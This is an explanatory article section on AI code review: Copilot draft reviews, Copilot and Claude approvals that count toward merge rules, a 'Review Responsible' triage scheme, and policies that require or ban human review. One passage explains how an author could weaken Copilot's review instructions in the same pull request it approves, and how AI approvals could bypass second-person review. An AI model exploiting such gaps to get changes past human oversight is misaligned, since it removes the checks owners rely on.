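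Where the author runs the review also affects whether colleagues see the AI's comments. In a code editor, the author can have Copilot check changes before sharing them, and colleagues never see its comments. Since 2025, teams have also been able to run it automatically on draft pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) presents this as a way for authors to improve a change before asking for human review. Copilot's comments on a draft behave like human comments, so they can still be visible when the reviewer opens the pull request unless someone hides them. One interviewee at Newman and colleagues' company complained that agents comment on entire files and make them impossible to review.

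A team could combine the two arrangements in which the reviewer looks for faults without seeing AI comments. The author would run an AI review before submission, a colleague would review the change unaided, and the AI would then check it again. This would remove routine faults early and preserve an independent human review. The team would have to pay for at least two AI reviews, each of which GitHub estimates at $0.25 to $5 at Copilot's default setting, plus computing time. No study appears to have tried the combination.

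### When an AI's approval counts

Many teams require one or more approvals before a change can merge. In July 2026, GitHub still told users that Copilot only left comments and couldn't satisfy this requirement or block a merge. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot can submit approvals that count the same as a colleague's, if administrators allow it.

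The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and limit it to particular files. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses.

In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot can now provide it, and the change can merge without a second person opening it. If two approvals are required, one person still has to approve. Counting Copilot's approval reduces the number of human reviews but doesn't make the remaining ones easier. A team that turned on Copilot approvals would see human comments per pull request fall even if each reviewer worked as before.

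Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even where Copilot's approvals don't count. Reviewers therefore see a verdict as well as comments, a combination similar to the one that raised agreement with the AI in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. It is unknown whether Copilot's verdict leads reviewers to approve changes they would otherwise have questioned.

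Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that authors can test new instructions before merging them. An author could therefore weaken the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing for approval. Administrators could reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to instruction files.

A separate rule covers code that Copilot writes. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person Copilot asks for a review, so another reviewer must approve. This prevents someone from assigning a task to an agent and then acting as its independent reviewer. If Copilot's own approvals also count, the rule may no longer guarantee that a second person reviews the code.

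Like GitHub, Anthropic offers AI approvals. Its *Claude Approvals* describes a check that reads a policy file in the repository. The file can set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. For example, a team could require two people to approve changes to payment code and let Claude approve changes to documentation. When several rules apply to one change, the strictest one applies.

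These tools let a team concentrate human effort on the riskiest code, but they don't ensure that people make that effort. In 2025, GitHub described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. If a person merges the pull request after Copilot approves it, that person can be the author. GitHub still advises users in its current documentation to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

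### One person decides which changes need human review

Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*. An AI reviews every change, and the change's author makes any corrections and resubmits the code until the AI has no more suggestions or the process reaches a limit set by the organisation. A person called the "Review Responsible" then decides, based on how critical or complex the change is, whether it can merge after the AI's review alone or colleagues should review it too.

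The researchers based the proposal on a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, not on a trial with people. Given 492 short AI-written Python solutions and a description of each problem, GPT-4o correctly judged whether the code worked 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 63.9%. GPT-4o also rejected 58% of another 164 solutions, all of them correct. When the code was already correct, GPT-4o's suggested version broke it about a tenth of the time. These errors support having the author make the corrections, so that a person considers each suggestion before it enters the code. The accuracy figures are out of date, but the researchers also wanted people involved so that they would share knowledge and ownership of the code, and that reason still applies with a better model.

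The possible savings are large. Imagine 100 changes that would each take 20 minutes to review, or 2,000 minutes in all. If the responsible person spends three minutes on each and sends 40 to colleagues, the total falls to

100 × 3 + 40 × 20 = 1,100 minutes.

The cost in missed bugs depends on which 40 the person chooses. Using the benchmark rates for Claude Opus 5, changes that people also review would let through 17.9% of their bugs and the others 28.1%. If the 40 changes contain 40% of the bugs, the team misses

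0.4 × 17.9 + 0.6 × 28.1 ≈ 24%

of all bugs. If the person chooses well and the 40 changes contain 70% of the bugs, the figure falls to about 21%, compared with 17.9% if colleagues review everything.

Choosing well may be difficult, since *Who Finishes the Job?* found little at merge time that indicated which changes would later need a fix. A person who knows the product may do better, because they can tell that a small change to a payment system is riskier than a large change to a help page. Meta's system for low-risk changes makes a similar choice automatically, which saves the responsible person's time but loses that judgement unless someone has built it into the risk estimate.

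Making one person responsible keeps team members from each assuming that someone else will look. But it gives that person many quick decisions in a row, which makes the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe more likely. The AI's review is also likely to influence that person's decision about whether it is enough, because it is the easiest thing to consult.

### Requiring or forbidding human review

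Organisations have adopted opposite policies on human review. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require a person to review every pull request, citing security and the need for human responsibility. The software company StrongDM instead instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Newman and colleagues also list OpenAI among the companies that have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

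Banning human review eliminates the time spent on it and leaves the AI and any automatic tests to catch every defect. People may still spend time writing instructions and tests or repairing faults later, so total human effort may fall by less than the review time saved. The team also loses a regular way of learning how its software works.

Requiring human approval guarantees less than a ban does, because a person can approve a change without reading it carefully. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A team that requires human approval but gives reviewers no extra time for a growing queue may get more approvals with less checking for each. No study appears to have compared the defects that get through under the two policies.
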